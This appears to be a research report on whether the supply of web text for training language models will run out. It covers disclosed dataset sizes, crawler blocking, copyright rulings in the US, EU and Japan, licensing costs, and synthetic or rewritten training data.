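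to reach the effective stock of 400T, which puts full use in mid-2030. Two data points make a weak trend, though. Measured from DeepSeek V2, which had 8.1T tokens in May 2024, the growth factor is 2.1 and the date moves up to the second half of 2029.

| Starting point | Growth a year | 400T reached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, 33T in April 2026 | 2.4 times, the past trend | early 2029 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.8 times, DeepSeek's pace since V3 | mid-2030 |
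| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 times, the pace from Llama 3 to DeepSeek V4 | 2032 |
| Inkling, 45T in July 2026 | 1.6 times, the pace from Llama 3 to Inkling | early 2031 |

Based only on disclosed training data, 2028 looks too early. Even if growth returned to its old rate, the milestone would come slightly after 2028. All four dates are still within Epoch AI's 80% range, which runs to 2032.

### What the token counts include

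These dates assume that every disclosed token is new, human-written text comparable with web text. Few developers publish enough detail to check this, but Microsoft AI does, and its figures show how much a disclosed token count can differ from the amount of web text in the training data.

| Source | Distinct tokens available | Tokens seen in training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4T | 16.4T | 2.22 |
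| Science and engineering | 2.2T | 4.7T | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3T | 1.6T | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6T | 0.9T | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7T | 1.4T | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1T | 4.5T | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1T | 0.5T | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2T | 30.0T | 1.03 |

Microsoft AI trained the model in the bottom row on the code more than twice and left out nearly half of the web text, so the training was not the single pass over 29T tokens that the row suggests. If each source counts for no more than its distinct tokens, the main run included at most about 17T different tokens. Microsoft AI then trained the model on another 3.55T tokens from the same collection, which raised the total by 12% without adding any new text.

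General web text made up 15% of the training run. The web's total share is higher, because web pages about science and mathematics count under those subjects. If all the science, mathematics, PDFs and foreign-language text came from the web too, the share would be 42%.

Code was the largest part, at 55%. Microsoft AI's 7.4T distinct tokens of code are more than nine times Educating Silicon's 2024 estimate of all public code. One likely reason is that Microsoft AI included not only finished files but also pull requests and commits, the records of proposed and accepted changes to a program. A developer can evidently get much more training text from a source by also collecting related records like these.

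Microsoft AI allowed no more than eight passes over any dataset, to guard against overfitting and diminishing returns. In an earlier experiment at close to full scale, it trained two models, each using 23 billion parameters per token, on different mixtures of about 20T tokens. The model trained on more science and engineering text was better at predicting such text early on, but the other model had overtaken it by the end of training. Microsoft AI suspected that the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the first model's mixture but only 0.3% of the second's. This is a single comparison, but it involved far more text than the repetition experiments behind the effective stock, and it is consistent with the 2026 studies that found repetition less useful for larger models.

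Synthetic data also makes up a large part of some token counts, though Microsoft AI used none in pretraining. Trinity Large was trained on 17T tokens sampled from a 20T-token mix. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8T tokens of synthetic text for that mix, including about 6.5T tokens of web pages rewritten in other forms, such as questions and answers. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, the model would have seen about 7T tokens of it and 10T tokens of other text. Tramel lists a more extreme case, Microsoft's earlier Phi-4, whose 10T training tokens were 40% synthetic, 15% rewritten web pages and 15% filtered web pages.

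Rewriting also lets a developer count the same web page more than once. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA rewrote high-quality Common Crawl pages using five different instructions, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. No two of the resulting texts are the same, but they contain little information that was not in the originals.

K2-Horizon's developers released its training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that web and question-answering text makes up 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes. Most of the rest is worked solutions, code reasoning, planning and similar material.

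Inkling's 45T tokens are hard to compare with any of these, because they cover four kinds of data and Thinking Machines Lab has not published the split. The company's EU filing lists more than 10T tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. Inkling cuts images into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, so a billion images of 800 by 800 pixels would add only about 0.4T tokens. The text could therefore be anything from 10T tokens to most of the 45T.

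Finally, the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. The Korean model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5T tokens, but *Motif 3* (2026) explains that the same text would be more than 15T tokens with other recent tokenizers, because the model's own tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Sirovatka and colleagues tested a similar method and needed 29% fewer tokens for English text. Differences of this size are larger than the gap between Llama 4 Scout and Inkling, but too small to explain why the record is so far behind the trend.

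Most of these adjustments lower the amount of distinct human text in the disclosed sets. Epoch AI defines dataset size by distinct tokens, so the sets probably fall further short of its projection than their headline counts do.

### What the leading labs keep secret

Most of the disclosed training sets come from developers with much less computation than the leading labs. By the usual formula (six operations per active parameter per token), DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. That is a quarter of the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A lab using as much computation as Grok 4 took could have trained on far more text.

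How much more depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 41T tokens, close to the trend for July 2025. But many recent models are sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token, and Microsoft AI places the compute-optimal range for its own sparse models at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. Those ratios give 91T to 129T tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio of about 670 gives nearly 240T, more than all the usable text on the indexed web.

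The highest figure is unlikely, since a lab that was short of text could use its computing power for a larger model or for reasoning training instead. But a leading lab could have been training on as much text in 2025 as the forecast projected, or much more, without outsiders knowing. Google publishes token counts for Gemma, its family of small open models, but these don't show how many tokens Gemini, its main model, was trained on. The largest Gemma 3 model, released in March 2025, was trained on 14 trillion tokens.

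Developers of open models also disclose little about their training data. Moonshot AI released no information about Kimi K3's training data when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Of these releases, 37 gave the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for breaking it down by subject and two for breaking it down by language. In comparisons between successive releases, scores fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Outsiders can therefore usually learn the size of an open model's training data but not its composition, and size alone is a poor measure of how much of the web the developer used.

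Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. A completed form can still reveal little, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) shows.

The form has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Thinking Machines Lab ticked the largest. Llama 3 would have belonged in that band in 2024, and so would a model trained on the full 400 trillion tokens. Even if every leading lab filed the form, the bands would be too broad to show whether training sets had reached the effective stock.

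The section on sources is more useful in principle, because it has a field for the most relevant domain names the developer crawled. Thinking Machines Lab did not name any domains, and instead described them as academic, scientific, mathematical, code-related and general-purpose resources. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl. The form shows that the company used licensed and synthetic text alongside its own crawl and did not train on user data, so the 45T cannot be read as a count of web pages.

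The company's other official documents contain even less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no token count, and the lab's *Training Data Documentation* gives the amount as "trillions of tokens". The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*). The company gave the precise figure, 45T tokens, in its launch announcement, where it had no legal duty to give one. Similarly, DeepSeek's technical report gives token counts and lists content types, while the model card that DeepSeek (2026) published alongside it mentions only "public data" and "licensed data".

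### Whether the data has already run out

Some prominent people in AI believe that the supply ran out before Epoch AI's date. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, said that AI had reached "peak data". A month later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in a livestream that in 2024 AI developers had used up essentially all of human knowledge for training.

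Sutskever argued that computation keeps increasing but there is only one internet, so pretraining can't keep improving by adding text as it had before. Epoch AI's projection makes nearly the same assumption, that the stock of text barely grows. "Peak" refers to the supply of data, which can stop growing long before anyone has used all of it. Sutskever didn't estimate how much text was left.

Musk's claim was much stronger, and taken literally, it conflicts with what labs have disclosed. The largest training set that Tramel lists for 2024 is Qwen 2.5's, at 18T tokens, about a seventh of the 130T of usable text on the indexed web. Alibaba doubled the size of its training set within eight months. For Musk to be right, a closed lab would have needed a training set about seven times larger than any disclosed one. Musk may have meant only the best text, such as books, papers and carefully chosen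 web pages. In that case, his date fits Epoch AI's original forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024.

People who work on pretraining have mostly described data as scarce relative to computation. Researchers who had trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said in a company podcast in April 2025 that the supply of some kinds of data now limited them more than computation did. Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Google's Gemini 3 and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, described a similar change in a podcast that December, from working as if data were unlimited to working with a limited amount. *Kimi K2* (2025) cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" as a reason to get more out of each token.

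None of them said that more pretraining had stopped improving models. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI argued in its report on Kimi K3 that open developers had neglected pretraining in favour of later stages, and would fall further behind closed models unless they trained larger models on more data.

The small size of the disclosed sets could support either side. The record may have stayed near 40T for over a year because developers had run out of good text, or because those who publish figures had limited computation or were spending more of it on reasoning training. DeepSeek doubled its training set between V3 and V4, which is evidence against a hard limit, but the company has not disclosed how much of the increase was synthetic.

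Microsoft AI's figures are better evidence because they include text that the company collected but didn't use. This came to at least 12.5T tokens of web text, PDFs and foreign-language text, and the company wrote that its web and PDF collections were "not exhausted even over a 30T-token run". In this case, at least, the developer chose to repeat code and mathematics while it still had new web pages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the web was used up in 2024.

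The same figures also show why researchers might feel short of text while still far from the projected limit. After filtering and deduplication, Microsoft AI had about 22T distinct tokens, including licensed material but not code. That is a sixth of the 130T that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the indexed web alone. Either the company's filters are much stricter than Epoch AI assumed, or its crawlers reached only part of the web, or the 130T estimate is too high. A training run 2.4 times as large would need 72T tokens, so Microsoft AI would have to find more text or train on everything it has an average of two and a half times.

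## Whether developers may collect and use the text

Website owners who don't want AI companies to use their text freely can block crawlers, sue, or ask for payment. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text doesn't account for these barriers, so their effect on the projection depends on how many of the roughly 130T usable tokens on the indexed web each one removes.

If developers lose a fraction *x* of that text, training sets that grow 2.4 times a year match the remainder sooner, by

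$$\Delta t = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln 2.4}$$

years. Losing a tenth of the text brings the date forward by about six weeks, and losing half brings it forward by nine or ten months. That is the effect on the quantity reading. The usable-text reading becomes harder to satisfy, since a developer who respects a block on even one useful page has not trained on all the usable text.

### How a website turns crawlers away

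Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a small file at a fixed address on their site that lists which parts each crawler may visit. The file identifies crawlers by name, so an owner can bar GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data, from the whole site and still admit Googlebot, which supplies Google's search engine. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, and compliance is voluntary. To bar a crawler, an owner must also either know its name or bar all crawlers at once.

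A login wall is harder to get past. The server sends the text only to people with an account, who have usually agreed to terms that forbid copying in bulk. Login walls barely reduce the 130T, though, because it already excludes most login-only text. They would matter more if large sites that are now open added them.

Network firms can also block crawlers. Cloudflare, the best known, relays traffic between visitors and about a fifth of all websites. It can recognise many crawlers by their addresses and behaviour and refuse to send them pages, even if they ignore robots.txt. In July 2025 it made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers. If every site using Cloudflare blocked every AI crawler and those sites held a fifth of the usable text, developers would lose access to 26T tokens and the date would move by three months. The real loss must be smaller, since customers can turn the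 block off.

### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed count of blocked tokens. It comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data. They examined the websites behind three open training sets drawn from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that had contributed the most tokens to each set, 3,950 in all after removing overlaps, and added a random sample of 10,000 from the ten million sites that appear in all three. They then used the Internet Archive's archived pages to check each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

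A token counted as restricted by robots.txt if its site barred at least one of seven organisations from all its pages. The seven were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training sets | about 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News, among the largest sites | 3% | nearly 45% |

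The increase in restrictions began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that website owners could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training. The three training sets had already been filtered, so the percentages of restricted text apply better to the usable text than to the raw stock. Losing 5% to 7% of the usable text would remove 7 trillion to 9 trillion tokens and move the date by about a month.

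Each developer lost less text than the total, because a site counted toward the total if it barred even one crawler. Among the largest sites in C4, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3% each, Google's AI training from 9.8%, Meta from 4.1%, and Google's search crawler from 1%. Some of these differences were probably accidental. About 4.5% of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not the name it uses. However, the count omits sites that closed only some of their pages.

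Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does. Longpre and colleagues estimated that 45% to 55% of tokens came from sites whose terms forbid crawling or AI use, with a margin of error of 30 percentage points for RefinedWeb. If those terms bound every developer, they would remove 59T to 72T tokens and bring the date forward by eight to eleven months, but most crawlers ignore them. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often conflict, and many sites whose terms forbid crawling had no robots.txt file.

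Paywalls and other limits on access don't keep all of a site's text out of a crawl. Between 4% and 11% of the tokens came from sites with such limits.

These restrictions don't delete existing copies. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl and still contains the 5% of its tokens that owners had restricted by 2024. The audit therefore measures how much a developer starting a new crawl in April 2024 would have had to leave out, which is more than an established developer had lost.

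### Measurements since 2024

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites it examined barred Common Crawl's crawler. About 6% barred the crawlers that fetch pages when a user of ChatGPT or Claude asks a question, and 4% barred Googlebot. These are shares of websites, and blocking is more common on large sites. In the 2024 audit, 3.4% of randomly chosen sites had a restrictive robots.txt, but such sites held 5.0% to 6.6% of the tokens, or 1.5 to 1.9 times their share of sites. If the same ratio held in 2025, the block on Common Crawl covered 14% to 18% of tokens, or 18T to 24T. This estimate is rough because the two studies chose their sites differently.

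It also counts some text that the 130T estimate never included. Google can't index the text of pages its crawler may not read, so most of the 4% of sites that bar Googlebot are already missing from the estimate.

Longpre and colleagues projected from their trend that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025. The later figures are consistent with a rise of that size or somewhat more, but the growth seems to have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, describes a surge in rules against AI crawlers on popular sites, followed by slower growth. It also mentions a small but growing number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers.

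The same review cites an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that some kinds of bot obeyed robots.txt more often than others. A count of blocked sites therefore shows what owners want, but developers may forgo less text than the count suggests. Cloudflare announced that it would add a line to the robots.txt files it manages, with separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. An owner can then refuse training and still appear in search results.

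Since old copies survive, blocks mainly affect future text. If the usable stock grows by 7% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's August 2024 report, it will rise from 130T tokens in 2024 to about 170T in 2028, of which 40T will be new. Blocks on 18% of the new text would keep 7T tokens from developers, or 4% of the total, and move the date by less than three weeks. Even blocks on half of the new text would move it by less than two months.

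This assumes that the developer has the old text. A newcomer can get much of it from Common Crawl's archive, but a company that has crawled the web itself for years has more. Even a developer that has the old text will find nothing in it about recent events, which is one reason token counts understate what developers lose when news sites block them.

### Copyright in the United States

Copyright protects most human-written text from the moment someone writes it, even if the page has no copyright notice. In the United States, a developer who copies it without permission can claim fair use, a defence that courts judge by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In the AI cases, courts have based their decisions mostly on purpose and market effect.

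The first of two rulings about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), came from the Northern District of California in June 2025. Judge William Alsup treated the copies that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models separately from those it kept in a permanent library. In his summary, reproduced by the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), Alsup called training on the books "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought was also a fair use, but keeping pirated books in the library was not.

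This ruling limits how a developer may obtain copies but does not restrict training itself. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes a passage in which Judge Alsup went further, describing piracy as infringing even if a company trains on the files immediately and then discards them. He did not decide the case on that ground because Anthropic had kept its copies. The point hardly matters for ordinary web text, since a crawler that reads an open page is not copying from a pirate site.

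Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, also ruled for an AI company, but for reasons less favourable to the industry. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found Meta's use of books highly transformative. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they offered no meaningful evidence that text from Meta's Llama models dilutes the market for their books. The ruling covers only those authors, and Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

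Market dilution means that, for example, a model trained on novels could help people produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer, even if no new book copies an old one. Publishers Weekly quoted Chhabria as saying he expected that plaintiffs "will often win" where they have better evidence of such effects. The law firm Fenwick compared the two decisions and noted that Alsup had rejected the idea. The judges also differed over piracy. Chhabria did not accept that Meta's use of pirated copies defeated its fair-use defence, but left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them. The authors suing Meta have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

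An appeals court ruled against an AI developer in September 2026, in a case about a product much narrower than a frontier model. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for legal research. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of a judicial opinion's points of law on Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a Third Circuit panel that this was not fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

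Here the limit applies to training itself, because the court judged how Ross used the headnotes, not how it got them. But Ross's system only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text of its own. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected the reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

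The case most relevant to web text is still open. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now hearing that suit with a dozen similar ones, including one by the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not yet ruled.

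The US government has taken OpenAI's side. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, its position is that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. A court that agreed with the foundation would leave the supply of training text intact.

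More lawsuits are coming. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright cases that month.

### How many tokens the cases involve

The works in dispute are a tiny part of the stock. The appeal over Ross concerned 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each one under 800 characters where possible, so they total less than half a million tokens. The 482,000 books in Anthropic's settlement hold about 0.06T tokens, at 120,000 tokens a book. The news publishers suing OpenAI claim rights to 10.8 million works, which would come to 0.02T tokens if each were as long as an average web page. Removing all of these works from every training set would reduce the usable text by less than a thousandth.

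The precedents could affect much more text. A ruling that training generally needs permission would cover almost all of the 130T tokens, because almost all of that text is copyrighted. A ruling based on market harm would be narrower, since a plaintiff has to show a market that AI could damage, which is much easier for a newspaper than for a hobby blogger. As a crude measure, Longpre and colleagues estimated that 24% to 45% of tokens in the three training sets came from sites with advertisements. If all those sites could win on market harm, 31T to 58T tokens would need a licence, and losing them would move the date by four to eight months.

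Even then, developers might still train on the text. Lawsuits take years, during which the developer trains several models, and most end in payments, as did the case against Anthropic that began in 2024.

### Europe and Japan

The EU settled much of this by statute. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, including for profit, if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Research institutions have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. European law therefore restricts training on works whose owners have opted out, and restricts how developers obtain copies of other works.

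This gives robots.txt legal weight in Europe that it lacks elsewhere, and the number of tokens developers would lose depends on what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. If only robots.txt and similar signals count, the 2024 audit implies a loss of 7T to 9T tokens. If ordinary terms of service also count, on the argument that software can now read them, the loss is 59T to 72T. Lawyers disagree about whether they do. It is also unclear how far a new opt-out affects copies that a developer lawfully made before it.

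Japan is much more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works for data analysis, commercial or not, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Owners cannot opt out. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and the standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. This limit excludes very little of the open web. A company that trains a model in Japan still has to respect European opt-outs to sell that model in the EU.

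| Case or law | Limits on training itself | Limits on obtaining copies |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | None: fair use | No permanent library of pirated books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | None for these thirteen authors; possible where there is evidence of market harm | Piracy did not defeat fair use; claim about distribution left open |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Yes, for a direct competitor | Not decided |
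| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU directive | Yes, where the owner has opted out | Access must be lawful |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | Only where the owner would suffer unreasonable harm | No separate rule in the article |

### What the text would cost

A developer who can't use text for free may be able to buy it. Anthropic's settlement is the largest payment so far. As ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported, a federal judge approved it in July 2026, at $1.5 billion or about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books. With 120,000 tokens in a book, the price is

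$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{0.12 \text{ million tokens}} = \$25{,}000 \text{ per million tokens}$$

For 100T tokens, that would be $2.5 trillion.

Licences for web text have been far cheaper. In February 2024 the press reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. If Reddit's archive holds very roughly 0.6T tokens, a year's access costs $100 per million tokens, and 100T tokens at that rate would cost $10 billion a year. The fee for US court records, about $370 per million tokens, is in between.

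| Basis | Per million tokens | For 100T |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $25,000 | $2.5 trillion |
| US court records, at 10 cents a page | $370 | $37 billion |
| Reddit's licence, for one year | $100 | $10 billion |

Neither the settlement nor the Reddit deal gives a true market price. Anthropic paid to end claims over pirated copies after Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, so the $3,000 is closer to a penalty than a licence fee. US law also sets damages per work, regardless of length, and the minimum is normally $750. If OpenAI lost to the news publishers and owed that minimum on all 10.8 million works, it would pay $8.1 billion, or about $430,000 per million tokens, which is more than anyone would pay for news articles.

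The Reddit figure, by contrast, is probably too low for other kinds of text, because Reddit doesn't pay its users for the posts it sells. Google also gets a steady supply of new posts, which may be worth more to it than the archive. If the fee is only for new posts, and each year's posts amount to a tenth of the archive's volume, the price is $1,000 per million tokens. Also, many deals are for something other than training, such as permission to show passages in answers.

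The larger obstacle to licensing is the number of owners. The text in Dolma came from 45 million websites, and about seven in ten of the sites in Longpre and colleagues' random sample belonged to organisations or individuals. A developer can negotiate with Reddit or a newspaper group, but negotiating with millions of small owners would cost more than their text is worth. Without some collective scheme, developers can license text only from the large sites.

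Licensing text is not always easy, even from large owners. Meta first tried to license books from publishers. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, it decided instead to train on LibGen, a pirate library it had downloaded in October 2022. Meta later argued that making developers pay would harm the public interest, but Judge Chhabria rejected that argument, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In the OpenAI litigation, Creative Artists Agency joined a brief arguing that training licences are workable.

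A developer wouldn't have to buy all 100T tokens, however. By 2025, robots.txt may have barred Common Crawl from collecting 18T to 24T tokens, which would cost around $2 billion a year at Reddit's rate. Companies could afford that, since Epoch AI estimates that their training runs could require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. At the settlement's rate, the same text would cost $450 billion to $600 billion, and a developer would do better to train again on text it already had.

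Licences also give developers access to different parts of the web. Some news sites block the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner has paid them. As such deals spread, each piece of usable text may be in at least one developer's training set without any single developer having all of it.

### Less text or worse text

Epoch AI has argued that copyright will hardly reduce the total volume of text but may deprive developers of some of the best sources. Measurements of blocking support the first claim. Robots.txt had restricted 5% to 7% of tokens by 2024 and perhaps two or three times as many a year later, far less than developers' own quality filters discard.

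A change in the law could make these figures obsolete. If courts enforced terms of service, developers would lose about half the usable text. If courts required permission for all training, and the owners of nine tenths of the text refused or could not be found, the effective stock would shrink from 400 trillion tokens to 40 trillion. Several developers have already disclosed training sets of about that size, so developers would have reached full use around 2025.

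A loss on that scale currently looks unlikely. Both California judges considered training highly transformative, the Third Circuit limited its ruling to a direct competitor, and the US government supports the developers. But no court has yet tested Chhabria's theory of market harm in a case with good evidence, and Stein could accept the theory.

The evidence that developers will lose the best sources is clearer on access than on quality. By 2024, owners of the largest sites had restricted 20% to 33% of their tokens, about four times the share for the web as a whole, and news publishers had restricted nearly half of theirs. If every news site withdrew all its text, developers would lose 12% to 23% of the tokens in the three training sets, equivalent to 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens of the usable stock.

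It is hard to say how much worse a model would be without news sites. Longpre and colleagues found that news made up nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sites, but fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled seemed to be about news or current affairs. Their sample was small and came from a site with mostly technical users, and a model may also use facts from news articles to answer questions about other topics. News is probably less important to most users than its share of the text suggests, though it matters more to people who ask about recent events.

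## Whether developers still need more web text

The projection assumes that developers will keep filling larger training sets with public web text. They can instead use text written by models, have models learn from tasks, or draw on the great deal of data people produce that has never been on the indexed web. They can also enlarge a model without adding any text.

### Rewriting existing pages

Developers can make a web page more useful for training by having a language model rewrite it in several forms, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Training on these versions repeats the same facts in different words, so the model can't simply memorise one wording.

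Moonshot AI rewrote its most factual text instead of training on the same text more times. *Kimi K2* describes a system that varies the style and point of view, rewrites long documents piece by piece to keep them coherent, and checks each result against the original. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy was 23.8% after repeated passes over the original text and 28.9% with ten rewrites.

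In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare many ways of rewriting text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. In the rewriting tests, half the tokens came from rewritten text and half from high-quality original web pages. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
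|---|---|
| FineWeb pages of low educational value | 8.8 |
| FineWeb pages of high educational value | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best web collection tested | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

Plain paraphrase did not help much. Niklaus and colleagues tried eight older rewriting instructions, and only the one that produces varied questions and answers beat the DCLM dataset. The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above a billion parameters, so rewriting takes little compute.

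Some of the gain may come from format, since the benchmarks include maths problems and questions about tables. The models also had plenty of web text available. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can improve on good pages, but not that it can replace new pages a developer can't get.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests the second case more directly. It reports that, with a small fixed collection of human text, models learned more from synthetic text based on that collection than from repeated passes over the original. Producing the synthetic text accounted for 27% of the total cost for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

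Qin and colleagues found much less benefit for larger models. They had a small model write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, and estimated the most that paraphrases could add, as a multiple of the original text:

$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

*D* is the amount of original text, *N* is the number of parameters, and *K*, *ρ* and *σ* are fitted constants. Both exponents are negative for paraphrasing (−1.52 and −1.30), so the benefit shrinks with model size and with the amount of text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a maximum gain of about 70% for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest size tested, and 3% for one with 7 billion.

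That seems to conflict with Moonshot AI's result, since *Kimi K2* describes a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. But the two tests measured different things. Qin and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary documents, while Moonshot AI measured how many facts its model could recall. Training on ten versions of an encyclopedia article may help a model recall its facts without making it better at predicting the rest of the web.

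Developers already rewrite text on a large scale. NVIDIA rewrote about 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset, according to Hugging Face. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists about 1 trillion synthetic tokens in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion tokens of synthetic code in the model's data, in addition to rewritten web pages. DatologyAI supplied that data and sells this service. It claims in *BeyondWeb* that its synthetic text trains models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data, but concedes that there is "no silver bullet" for making good synthetic text.

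Developers could reach the projected training set size with far fewer web pages by rewriting each page several times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708. At those lengths, a page plus ten rewrites has 6.7 times as many tokens as the page alone. A developer could then build a 380T-token training set from 57T tokens of web pages, less than half of the usable web.

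### Problems with checkable answers

Models can also write new training material, which works best where a program can check it. A developer can have a model write a hundred solutions to a programming problem, run each against tests, and train the next model on the ones that pass. Epoch AI argued in its August 2024 report that this can produce text better than the model's average output, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data.

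Generating a whole training set this way would be expensive. Epoch AI considered a new model with ten times the training computation of the model that writes its data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the older model has about a third as many parameters (one divided by the square root of ten). It reasons step by step to improve its answers, which makes each token ten times as costly. If the new model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, writing the data takes

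$$2 \times \frac{N}{\sqrt{10}} \times 10 \times D \approx 6.3\,ND$$

operations. Training on it takes 6*ND*, so synthetic data roughly doubles the cost. Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative, though DeepMind had once gone much further, spending about 100 times as much computation on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero as on training it.

AI models already produce enough text to fill a large training set. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate as 36.5 trillion words a year. That is about 46 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest disclosed training set, but much of it is routine answers to users' questions.

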